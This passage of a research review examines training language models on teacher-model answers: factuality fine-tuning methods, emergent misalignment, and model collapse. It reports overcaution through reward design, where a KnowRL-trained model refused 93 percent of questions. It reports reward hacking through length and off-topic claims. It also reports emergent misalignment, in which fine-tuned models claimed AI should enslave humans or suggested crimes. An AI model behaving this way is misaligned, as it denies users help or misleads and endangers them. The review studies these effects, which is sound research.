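Some of these failures are weaker evidence against the methods than they seem, because the runs differed from the original training. The FactGRPO run had about a tenth of the published training steps, and the FactAlign run left out general conversation data that the original included. The released FactAlign model did improve on its starting model, by 2.7 points. FLAME still improved precision, but the FLAME paper's claim that the method does not reduce helpfulness did not hold up.

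KnowRL's accuracy rose after training only because the measure ignores refusals. The released model refused 93.0 percent of 500 questions, compared with 10.2 percent before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. The rewards encourage refusal. A correct answer scores 2, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 1, so if the model is right with probability $p$, the expected reward for an attempt is $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$. This is less than the reward for refusing whenever $p$ is below two thirds.

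Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and tested every resulting model the same way. They scored biographies using VeriScore with web search, and they also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Method | Biography precision | Supported claims per biography | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 12.0 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 10.6 | 42.4% |
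| FactAlign | 34.3% | 11.7 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 11.3 | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 10.1 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 0.4 | 17.0% |

No method was significantly better overall than the untrained model. FAITH was significantly more precise on biographies when the researchers counted only relevant claims, but its average biography had shrunk from 274 words to 3. FactGRPO's F1 on biographies, also counting only relevant claims, rose by a significant 1.7 points, but the gain was no longer significant when the researchers slightly raised the number of claims that a complete answer should contain. FactGRPO also did significantly better than the untrained model when the researchers checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web.

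The failures occurred mainly because the rewards favored something other than accuracy. FactGRPO's reward rests mostly on $S/(1+T)$, where $S$ of an answer's $T$ claims have support. If half the claims are supported, an answer with two claims scores 0.33 and one with twenty scores 0.48, so longer answers score better. True claims also count when they are off topic. When asked about a humorist named Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84. FAITH's training answers came from short trivia questions, so the model learned to answer in a word or two. FLAME's reward even ranked the untrained model's answers above those of the model trained with FLAME.

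The comparison also put the methods at a disadvantage. Each had one training run, mostly on a reduced budget, and the starting model was already a finished assistant with less room to improve. In NOVA's experiments, which started from a less polished model, a version of FLAME's preference training raised biography precision from 42.4 to 47.2 percent. For the common test, Amatya and colleagues also reused FLAME training answers written by people and by Llama 2 70B, although the method is supposed to use the student's own answers so that the content is familiar to the student. If the familiarity view is right, this removed much of the method's benefit.

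### An experiment that would settle the question

No study has varied the truth and the familiarity of the training claims separately while holding everything else fixed. The closest is the small experiment by Lewis and colleagues, in which correcting the answers by hand made almost no difference on 50 questions.

A better experiment would start with one set of teacher answers. People would label each claim as true or false, and repeated questioning would establish whether the student could already recall it. The researchers would then train students on several versions of the answers:

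- the original answers
- the same answers with every false claim corrected
- the same answers with unfamiliar true claims replaced by familiar true ones
- the same answers with the claims that an NLI checker rejects replaced by true ones
- the same answers with an equal number of random claims replaced by true ones

Replacing claims instead of deleting them would keep the answers the same length, and every version should contain refusals to the same prompts. The replacements would have to be as detailed as the originals, or vague answers could again be mistaken for accurate ones. The researchers should also record which corrections the student could already recall, because a correction can be as unfamiliar to the student as the error it replaces.

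If students repeat errors, the corrected answers should produce the best student, especially on the corrected subjects. If moderate error rates do little harm, the original and corrected answers should produce nearly equal students. If unfamiliar claims do more harm than false ones, replacing unfamiliar true claims should help more than correcting the same number of false ones. The difference between students trained on the human corrections and those trained on the checker's would show how much the checker's mistakes harm the student.

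The grading should not rely on the checker that selected the data, and it should count true and false claims per request, including requests the student refuses. To detect a three-point difference in precision between two students near 60 percent, people would have to label about 4,200 claims from each, and more if errors cluster within answers. Grading several training runs per version would multiply that number.

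## Whether false answers change behaviour beyond the facts taught

Training on bad answers in one narrow field can make a model behave badly in others. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, whereas the original GPT-4o never did. With GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50 percent. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code didn't cause it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. They therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the answers matters as well as their content.

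Training on bad advice has a similar effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained it on each set. Every set caused misalignment, and subtle errors caused slightly more than obvious ones. After training on wrong car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly.

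Much of that advice could hurt someone who followed it, though, unlike a wrong opening date for the Opera House. Ordinary factual errors are a concern here only if harmless false answers can cause misalignment.

### Harmless answers, increasingly wrong

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues tested this in *Knowingly Wrong*, using school mathematics problems, trivia, cooking questions and the rules of sports. They instructed a model to answer each question incorrectly, then had it rewrite the answer three times, making it worse each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated how wrong each version was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. For example, a trivia answer at the mildest level puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one at the worst level has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

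The researchers removed the instructions and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on each level separately. The share of its answers to unrelated questions that were misaligned was 4 percent after training on the mildest mathematics errors and more than 60 percent after training on the worst. Misalignment also rose with wrongness in the other three subjects, and the pattern appeared in a smaller Qwen model and in Gemma 4 31B. General knowledge scores hardly changed, apart from a modest drop after some of the trivia training, so the misalignment was not simply a general loss of ability. The models' internal activity on neutral questions shifted most toward patterns associated with dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism.

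### Measuring what a model believes

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the misalignment comes from training a model to state things it still represents as false. They tested this using two measures of belief.

One is a multiple-choice question with six options: the true answer and one wrong answer from each level. The researchers reordered the options so that each appeared under every letter, then averaged the probability the model gave each option across the orderings.

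The other is a truthfulness probe, which reads the model's internal activations, as the internal filter in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* did. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, describe how to build one. They ran 800 true and 800 false statements through a model, recorded the activations $h$ at the last token of each, and fitted weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

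$$s = w\cdot h + b$$

is high for true statements and low for false ones. A new statement's score then shows which group it resembles. The probe may be picking up something other than belief, such as how plausible a statement is or how likely it is to appear in text, as the researchers acknowledge.

Before training, both measures ranked the wrong answers by how wrong they were. The less probability the untrained Qwen model gave to a set of wrong answers, the more misaligned it became after training on them. The correlation was above 0.8 in every subject on Betley and colleagues' questions, and above 0.7 on a second question set. This is weaker evidence than it looks because each subject had only five levels of wrongness. Anything that rises steadily with wrongness will correlate about as well, including how absurd an answer is or how deliberate the error seems.

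After training, the model wrote answers as wrong as those it had learned from, but still gave the true option a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this an internal inconsistency and attribute the misalignment to it.

Wang and colleagues propose a mechanism that may explain how training on wrong answers leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker from its early training text, some of them malicious. Training on wrong answers may strengthen its imitation of malicious speakers, because imitating them makes wrong answers more probable. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found an internal feature, which they named the "toxic persona", that was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Artificially increasing the feature's activity made the original model misaligned, and decreasing it reduced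 misalignment in the others.

On this account, the effect of training on a false answer should depend on whether the student model already believes it. Suppose the false answer is the date 1975, and the student gives it a probability of 0.02 when answering as an honest speaker and 0.20 when answering as a liar. Training on 1975 then favors answering as a liar. If the student already believes the wrong date and gives it a probability of 0.60 as an honest speaker, the same training favors answering honestly.

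### One false fact at a time

In their second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues changed one fact at a time. They started with 20 facts and kept the 12 that the untrained model clearly represented as true, including the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum. For each fact they wrote 120 questions that did not assume either outcome, such as a request from someone in London for help planning a weekend in Paris. They generated false answers in two ways.

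For the "instructed-false" version, the researchers told the model to answer incorrectly, as if Remain had won, and never to acknowledge that this was false. For the "immersive-false" version, they described a world in which Remain had won, including the consequences, and told the model it knew this was true. They removed both kinds of instruction before training.

They then used the probe to measure how much of the original belief had survived:

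$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}}-\bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{s}_{\text{true}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{false}}$ are the average probe scores of true and false statements about the fact, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated prompts. A large positive value means the model still represents the truth as true, and a negative value means it represents the falsehood as true instead.

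All the models trained on instructed-false answers asserted the false fact, but those that retained more belief in the truth were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on Betley and colleagues' questions and 0.77 on the second set. The 0.96 appears to exclude Pluto, the one fact for which the model was more misaligned than expected from its remaining belief in the truth. The 0.77 is imprecise because there were so few facts, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.35 to 0.93.

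The immersive version caused less misalignment on 11 of the 12 facts. On the remaining fact, about mitochondria, it caused less on the first question set and the same amount on the second. For several facts the difference was tiny.

These results fit both the belief explanation and Betley and colleagues' idea about apparent intention. A model instructed to deceive wrote the instructed-false answers, and some trace of that may remain in the wording. A word-count classifier distinguished the two versions 89 percent of the time, but did little better than chance on a fact it was not trained on. When surviving belief was the same, the immersive version still tended to cause less misalignment, so belief can't be the whole explanation.

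The probe results from the two experiments are also hard to reconcile. In the first, the models trained on the worst answers were the most misaligned, and the probe separated their false answers from true ones least well. In the second, the probe separated truth from falsehood best in the most misaligned models. Only the multiple-choice probabilities from the first experiment support the idea of surviving belief.

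Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on bad medical advice until it was misaligned, then used probes to score false statements on other subjects. Statements denying or excusing historical atrocities moved 28 percent of the way from the model's typical score for false statements to its typical score for true ones. When challenged, the model defended 56 percent of the false claims that the researchers had written into its answers. When they instead fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures, false beliefs from those figures' times moved only 5 percent of the way, and the model defended 14 percent of them. So misalignment can come with a change in what a model represents as true. This doesn't quite contradict *Knowingly Wrong*, which measured belief in the fact being taught, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues measured belief in other claims.

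Safety filters missed almost all of the false answers when Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested them on seven of the twelve facts. Llama Guard, which detects harmful text, flagged at most 2.25 percent of the answers about any one fact, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.25 percent. Both flagged more than three quarters of the answers in sets of dangerous medical and financial advice. Comparing answers with a reference document tests for falsehood instead of harm. An NLI model given an article about the referendum should easily reject the claim that Remain won.

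### How many wrong answers it takes

Every training answer in the false sets of *Knowingly Wrong* was false, but a teacher's output would never be entirely false. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers about code, finance, health or law, of which 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent were wrong. They had a model judge the results, and the table gives the share of harmful answers to general questions.

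| Wrong answers in training | Code | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 25 or 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 90% | 0% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 29.7% | 46.5% |

Ouyang and colleagues found that no model gave a harmful answer to the general questions until more than half of its training data was wrong. They conclude that even 10 percent of wrong data causes a dramatic drop in both performance and safety, but this result doesn't support the claim about safety. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the effect of 10 to 25 percent of wrong data as insignificant.

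Performance within each field changed after training with 10 percent errors, but probably not because of the errors. The judge rated 89 of the original model's 100 finance answers as excellent. After training with 10 percent obvious errors, it rated 16 as excellent and almost all the rest as good. The number of excellent answers was 14 with 25 percent errors and 17 with 50 percent. If errors had caused the drop, more of them should have made it worse. Fine-tuning on shorter or plainer answers could have the same effect, but Ouyang and colleagues report no model trained only on correct answers for comparison. Their "100 percent correct" case is the original GPT-4o without fine-tuning. In code, the share of poor or dangerous answers went from 4 percent before training to 3 percent after training with 10 percent errors.

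The safety test was also small. The percentages in the table are consistent with about 40 scored answers per model. If so, a true rate as high as about 7 percent could still produce a result of zero. The paper also repeats the finance figures where the health results should be.

With 6,000 training answers in total, Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when 25 percent of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code only when 75 percent of the answers were insecure. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5 percent, before the models gave any misaligned answers.

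Standard test questions can miss the problem too. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful answers. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 22.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when it was asked to use a template that resembled the coding data. Some misalignment appeared in this format even when only 5 percent of the training data was insecure code.

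*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, fine-tuned models gave worse answers to prompts that the original model had represented as similar to the training data (the average correlation between distance and how bad the answers were was −0.73). If the travel app's student were damaged in this way, the damage would probably show most in answers to questions like a tourist's, and a general safety test might not detect it.

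The number of wrong answers seems to matter less than whether right answers are mixed in with them. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, and about 45 percent of its test answers were misaligned. Training on a random 5 percent of that data, about 295 examples, had roughly the same effect. Yet GPT-4o showed no misalignment in Ouyang and colleagues' tests after training on 3,000 wrong answers mixed with 3,000 right ones. The models and data differ, but the right answers probably prevented much of the misalignment.

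Some wrong answers also do more damage than others. When Paulo and colleagues removed the 20 percent of examples their method rated most influential, misalignment fell to about 40 percent. Removing the least influential 20 percent raised it to almost 55 percent, and removing a random 20 percent made hardly any difference. Which examples mattered most depended on the model, so a list of harmful answers made for one model may not work for another.

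### Mistakes that nobody intended

In nearly all these experiments, the wrong answers came from a model instructed to produce them. The closest test of accidental errors is an additional experiment by Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 5,000 poor mathematics answers written by people. Among models that stayed coherent, fewer than 1 percent of answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. In the same study, fine-tuning on wrong mathematics answers that GPT-4o had written on request did cause misalignment.

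This suggests that honest mistakes are much less dangerous, but the comparison is confounded. Training on human text, even good human text, often made the model incoherent within five to ten steps, so the models that stayed coherent may have had too little training to learn much from the errors. Wang and colleagues did not test a teacher model's accidental errors, which would come in text more natural to the student.

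The belief explanation also suggests that most accidental errors do little harm. If the student is a copy of the teacher, it will usually share the teacher's stable mistakes, so training on them creates no conflict with its existing beliefs. If it is a smaller model, it often has no belief about the obscure subjects on which teachers hallucinate. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues excluded facts of this kind, dropping candidates that were all events after the model's training cutoff, for which it had no true belief to contradict. Their results therefore don't cover the case that most resembles an ordinary hallucination.

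A mistaken teacher also writes more like the immersive version than the instructed one. It treats 1975 as the real opening date, and the rest of what it writes about the building will tend to fit that date.

A conflict can still arise when the teacher gets wrong a fact that the student has learned correctly, perhaps because the teacher is older or comes from a different model family. This happens in the earlier example, where the student gave 1973 a probability of 0.60 and 1975 only 0.02. There is some evidence that training on another model's answers is riskier than self-training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately false trivia answers, with an instruction in each prompt to answer trivia falsely and everything else truthfully. When they tested it with the same instruction, 21.6 percent of its answers to non-trivia questions were misaligned if another model had written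 the training answers, compared with 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written them.

Ordinary training data probably contains few false claims that contradict what the student model has already learned. If 5 percent of a teacher's claims are false and the student has firmly learned the truth about one in ten of those, the conflict affects one claim in 200. Training on flawed reasoning data seems to do fairly little harm to students, but the studies that found this measured accuracy, which would not reveal changes in behaviour beyond the facts taught.

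A direct test would use errors that a teacher model made without being told to. Before training, researchers could check whether the student model identifies each error as false, accepts it as true or does neither. They would then train separate students on equal numbers of errors from each of these three groups, at several proportions from a few percent to the whole dataset, and compare them with students trained on correct answers to the same questions. The belief explanation predicts misalignment only in students trained on errors they had identified as false. If apparent intention matters instead, none of the students should become misaligned. The test would need many questions, and some should resemble the training data. Distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.5 percent from one of 1.5 percent would take about 1,500 answers from each student.

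An easier check would be to ask Sturgeon and colleagues' role-playing models general questions. These models state falsehoods that their probes still mark as false. If this mismatch is enough to cause misalignment, the models should give misaligned answers.

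## Whether errors build up when each model trains the next

A model trained on another model's answers can generate training data for the next, passing on the false answers it learned along with new mistakes of its own. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) drew wide attention to this problem. The paper uses the term "model collapse" for a process in which each generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data. Early on, the models lose rare content. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has little variety.

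### Why rare content goes first

If a fact makes up a share $q$ of what a model writes, and the next training set contains $M$ items drawn from that model, the chance that the set lacks the fact is $(1-q)^M$. This is about 37 percent for a fact that appears once per set on average, and about one in 22,000 for a fact that appears ten times. A model trained only on a set that lacks the fact can't learn it, and neither can later models trained only on that model's output.

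If the loop runs long enough, chance removes everything except one item, but this takes a very long time with a lot of data. In *Position*, an essay on what researchers mean by model collapse, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) estimate that developers could train trillions of models on web-sized data before noticing the start of collapse. A single rare fact can still disappear in the first round.

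Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect of training each model on the previous one's output, using OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it continue every 64-token passage, and trained the next model on the continuations. The first model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 34 on real text. Training on generated text alone raised it by 20 to 28 points, but the increase was minor when each round included a random 10 percent of the original text. In one example, given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about architecture with muddled dates, and the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colors.

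### Losing variety and losing accuracy

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Most concern average prediction error or lost variety. The one closest to factual error concerns the appearance of content that the original data do not support.

A model can lose variety without becoming less accurate. Suppose 90 percent of the answers in a dataset say the Sydney Opera House opened in 1973 and 10 percent say 1975. If each round only draws new answers at random in proportion to the old ones, the dataset eventually contains a single year, with a 90 percent chance that it is 1973. Over many such questions, average accuracy stays at 90 percent, but the answers to any one question end up all right or all wrong. If the teacher instead always gives its most probable answer, every answer is 1973 after one round.

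Accuracy falls only if something else happens, such as each model adding errors that were not in its training data, or losing a rare fact and guessing when asked about it. Perplexity on Wikipedia text doesn't measure how often either happens.

### Answers that stay fluent and become wrong

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, measured accuracy directly. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and 8,000 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens each. In every round, they replaced 25, 50 or 100 percent of the passages with text generated by the previous model, then fine-tuned on the resulting set. They then asked 100 questions in each of five subjects: global facts, world religions, geography, US history and world history.

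The paper describes three stages. The model first answers accurately, then gives well-formed, confident answers that are less accurate, and finally writes gibberish. When trained only on generated text, the model reached the last stage within a few generations. When generated text made up 25 percent of the training data, it stayed accurate for longer and then moved into the middle stage. On a question about Spanish motives in the Americas, for example, it chose the right answer in generation 4, but by generation 6 it chose a wrong one with a probability of 0.94.

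The researchers also used natural language inference to score whether the right answer entailed the model's response. When all the training text was model-generated, this score rose in later generations because long stretches of gibberish happened to share words with the right answers. A developer who tracked only this score would have wrongly thought the model was recovering.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the general passages with passages about religion. Accuracy on the religion questions then fell by 0.0005 per generation, compared with 0.0084 with general text. With 100 questions, that is a loss of less than one right answer over all 15 generations, compared with nearly one per generation with general text. The paper attributes the difference to the match between the training text and the test, but the narrower text may also have changed the model less.

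The paper has several weaknesses. It tested only one small model, and one of its appendices reverses the definition of the synthetic share, so that "25 percent" would mean 75 percent generated text. The researchers almost certainly used the main text's definition, because under the appendix's definition the model would have produced gibberish after training on purely real text. In a table of sample answers, the starting model answers the same question correctly in two conditions and incorrectly in the third, although it should be the same unmodified model in all three.

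It is also unclear how much of the decline comes from lost knowledge. On the US history questions, average accuracy was 72 percent with one prompt format and 41 percent with another, so much of the damage was probably to the model's ability to follow the format. Some questions also supplied a passage to read, so they did not test knowledge alone. No model went through the same rounds with only real text, so the results don't show how much harm comes from repeated fine-tuning itself.

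Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, trained successive generations of Qwen 2.5 models on 5,000 medical questions, each with a source text. They compared training each new generation on the previous model's answers with training it on the original human answers. After three rounds of generated answers, the share of diseases and chemicals in the 3-billion-parameter model's answers that also appeared in the source text had fallen by 24 percentage points. With human answers, it rose by 9 points. Answers grew from 42 to 60 words with training on generated answers and shrank from 43 to 38 words with training on human answers. A model with half a billion parameters showed the same pattern, with a smaller gap.

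So repeated fine-tuning can't explain the decline. But the measure accepts only exact names and counts synonyms as unsupported, so it doesn't show how many answers were false. The models also generated answers with a penalty for repeated words and a ban on repeated three-token sequences, which may have pushed the answers away from the source's wording. Shumailov and colleagues had found that a repetition penalty made the results of their own training loop worse.

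### The reply that collapse depends on throwing data away

In the most damaging experiments, each generation's output replaces the data before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that this replacement causes the collapse. In practice, generated text accumulates on the web alongside human text, and the next model can learn from both.

Researchers trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on a set of simple children's stories, then had each model write a new set of the same size to train the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, prediction error rose with every round. When they kept all the stories, error stayed level or fell. Both results held for every model size they tried. Replacing the old stories with a larger and larger generated set slowed the rise in error but did not stop it.

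They also proved a version of this result for linear regression. If $E_1$ is the first model's error, the error after $n$ rounds is

$$E_n = n\,E_1 \ \text{ with replacement}, \qquad E_n \le E_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < 1.65\,E_1 \ \text{ with accumulation}$$

The $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the accumulated data, so its random error moves the estimate $1/i$ as far as it would if the model were trained on that batch alone, and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. The total squared error added this way stays below a fixed limit, even though the share of real data goes to zero.

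This is a strong reply to the claim that models must become useless, but a weaker one to concerns about factual errors. Children's stories contain few facts to get wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues also acknowledge that the results on accumulation concern average prediction error and have not been extended to the other kinds of collapse. The proof assumes that each round's errors are random, not systematic.

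A simple calculation shows the difference. Let $f$ be the share of false claims in the training data and $r$ the share of the data that is real text without errors. Suppose each model repeats every false claim it learned and also gets a share $a$ of the true ones wrong. If the rest of the data comes from the newest model, the next share of false claims is

$$f' = (1-r)\,\big[f + a(1-f)\big]$$

With $a = 0.02$ and no errors at the start, the results are as follows.

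| Training data in each round | False after 10 rounds | False after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Newest model's text only | 18% | 87% |
| 10% real text, the rest from the newest model | 11% | 15% |
| 50% real text, the rest from the newest model | 2% | 2% |
| All real and generated text so far, in equal batches | 4% | 8% |

With accumulation, the share of false claims grows slowly toward 100 percent, but it levels off if the share of real text stays constant. The calculation is pessimistic in one way, because a real model would sometimes correct a falsehood that conflicts with other things it has learned.

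### What each guarantee requires

Several theoretical results from 2025 and 2026 give conditions under which the loop stays stable, and they don't all require the same thing.

Some results rely on a steady supply of real data. In *A Theoretical Perspective*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that a constant proportion is enough for transformers, the usual design of language models, when they learn from examples in a prompt. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* (2026) proves that a shrinking share fails in the long run, and that under a Gaussian model a constant share does better even when the total amount of real data is the same. This seems to contradict the result on accumulation, where the real share also shrinks to zero. Accumulation probably differs because it also keeps the early generated data, which are closer to the original. In the calculation above,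 the ceiling rises toward 100 percent as $r$ approaches zero.

He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, assume that developers collect new real data in every round. They argue that reusing one fixed batch of real data can prevent collapse, but that the generated data can never contain more information than that batch. If the real data are new each round, generated data can improve the estimate, provided the real data get enough weight. With equal amounts of real and generated data, the best weight for the real data is about 0.62, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Weighting every example equally is always worse. Developers can apply such weights only if they can tell real text from generated text.

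Other methods check the model's output instead of using real data. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, prove that even a model trained entirely on generated data can avoid collapse by keeping only the outputs in which it is confident. Whether this removes factual errors depends on whether the model is less confident in wrong answers than in correct ones. The wrong answer about Spanish motives had a probability of 0.94, so a confidence filter would probably have kept it.

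An external checker adds information to the training loop, but it also determines which answers the models end up giving. For linear regression, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* proves that with enough accepted data in each round, the model's estimate converges to the checker's own estimate. A stricter checker only speeds up the convergence. If the checker is slightly biased, the model may improve for a while and then stall or get worse. By the same logic, if each round's answers are filtered against an encyclopedia article with a wrong date, the models should eventually settle on that date.

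The same paper tested a small language model on news summaries for 15 rounds. Each round kept only the one-eighth of generated summaries closest to human-written ones. Scores rose and then leveled off with this filter, but stayed near the starting point without it. The filter required a human-written summary of every article, which a developer producing new answers would not have.

### Which assumptions match current practice

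When developers train a model from scratch, they keep old text, add new text and filter both, so full replacement describes their practice poorly. But they can't train on everything, so a better match is probably a setup that Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested in *Collapse or Thrive*, where real and generated data accumulate and each model trains on a fixed-size subset. In that setup, prediction error rose slowly over the generations instead of exploding as it did with replacement.

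Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is closer to replacement, since one teacher may write the whole dataset and a newer teacher may rewrite it a year later. But the student still starts from a model trained largely on human text, and the chain of teachers is short. With $a = 0.02$, three rounds of full replacement would make about 6 percent of the claims false.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, studied a loop with more realistic safeguards. Their models wrote new questions, a stronger model checked the answers, and the data accumulated. Every new model started from the same base. Qwen 3 4B averaged 71.1 percent on four reasoning tests before training. It averaged 71.5 percent after training on data from a standard generation method, 71.9 percent with human data, and 72.9 percent with their own method,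 which aims new questions at the model's weaknesses.

But a model's average score can rise while some of its skills get worse. Luo and colleagues broke down the results of a Llama 3 model trained on accumulated generated data and found that some skills that were already strong, such as solving problems about money, had improved, while some weak ones, including algebra, had worsened. If knowledge of facts behaves the same way, a student model could improve on well-known subjects and lose knowledge of obscure ones, and its score on a general test would still rise.

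The first benchmark results are less reassuring for continual pretraining, a more realistic kind of training in which a trained model goes on learning from raw text. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues studied it with collapsebench, a framework they introduced in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs* (2026). Accuracy fell consistently over the rounds when the share of generated text was high. Realistic filtering reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

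Developers may also not know what that share is. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) points out that most remedies assume someone can tell generated text from human text, and proposes a score that estimates contamination from the text alone. In the paper's small fine-tuning test, contaminated data did not lower accuracy, but most of that data had been through only one round of generation.

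Nearly all of this research trains models on output from earlier or later versions of the same model. Companies also train their models on web text, which includes output from other companies' models. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) describes this case as little studied. Output from other companies' models could supply facts that a model has lost, but it could also contain the same mistakes.

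## Outdated answers, and tests whose answer keys are wrong

A teacher model can give an outdated answer without making anything up. If its training data end in 2021, it will answer that the Sydney Opera House's Concert Hall is closed for renovation, but the hall will have reopened by the time a student model repeats that answer to tourists.

Suppose the company checks three claims against two versions of the same encyclopedia article. The 2021 version states that the hall closed for renovation in 2020 and will reopen in 2022. The 2023 version states that it closed in 2020 and reopened in July 2022. Each cell gives invented but plausible probabilities, first of entailment and then of contradiction.

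| Claim | 2021 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| The Concert Hall is closed for renovation | 0.96 / 0.02 | 0.02 / 0.96 |
| The Concert Hall is open | 0.02 / 0.95 | 0.94 / 0.02 |
| The Concert Hall was closed for renovation in 2021 | 0.95 / 0.01 | 0.93 / 0.02 |

The verdict on the first claim reverses, although its wording is the same. A filter that uses the old article keeps the outdated answer and deletes the correct one from a newer teacher model. The last claim passes both checks because it includes a date.

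A teacher model that writes from documents can still repeat outdated facts from them. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, tested models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from 2019 that each come with a passage. Without the passages, Qwen 2.5 7B's answers matched current answers from a web search 2.7 percentage points more often than they matched the test's key. With the passages, they matched the current answers 12.2 points less often than the key. According to *It's All Training*, every fact to be memorized in the SYNTH training set comes from a Wikipedia passage, so a set like this would presumably pick up whatever was out of date in those passages.

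Recent questions can show how outdated a model is only if they are about things that change. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) used questions posted on the Reddit forum r/AskReddit in September 2025. Llama 3.1 8B summarized the replies to each question into a reference answer. Four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, then answered 11,515 of the questions. An NLI model classified 3 to 9 percent of their answers as entailed by the reference answers, 4 to 7 percent as contradicted by them, and the rest as neutral.

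Krishnappa and colleagues acknowledge that they measured agreement with the community, not factual correctness, so the contradiction rate isn't an error rate and is a poor measure of outdated knowledge. Some questions are about opinions or habits, such as whether people shower in the morning or at night. When asked for the strangest unsolved mystery, Gemma 2 9B named Amelia Earhart's disappearance and got a similarity score of 99.5 percent, even though the summary didn't mention it.

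### Teaching a student that something has changed

The loss on a training target reflects only how improbable the target is under the student model. If the student has learned that the Concert Hall is closed, the true update "open" therefore produces a high loss, just as a falsehood would. Training on the update may carry the same risks as training on a falsehood, including the misalignment that researchers have caused by implanting false facts. Filters based on familiarity worsen the problem. For example, NOVA, which favors targets that match the student's own answers, would rank "closed" far above "open".

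Dates can remove the conflict between an old fact and its replacement, because "closed in 2021" and "open since July 2022" are both true. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) generates training texts that state both facts and when each was true, such as when a footballer played for each club. It uses about 88 short texts for each of 8,819 changes. Ordinary continued training on these texts led to 88.4 percent accuracy on questions about the old and new facts. The paper's own method, which trains the model to prefer one answer over another, reached 98.1 percent. Both figures may be too high, because the judge only checked whether the expected answer appeared, and the model often also gave the facts for other periods.

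A developer can also supply current facts when the student answers, without changing the student's stored knowledge. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) lists retrieval and updates in the prompt among the existing methods, alongside fine-tuning and direct edits to stored facts. A student with outdated knowledge can still answer correctly about the Concert Hall if it finds a current page and bases its answer on that page.

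### A test that rewards the teacher's mistakes

Suppose a teacher writes the answer key for a 100-question test and gets 10 answers wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90, while a model that copies the teacher's answers scores 100.

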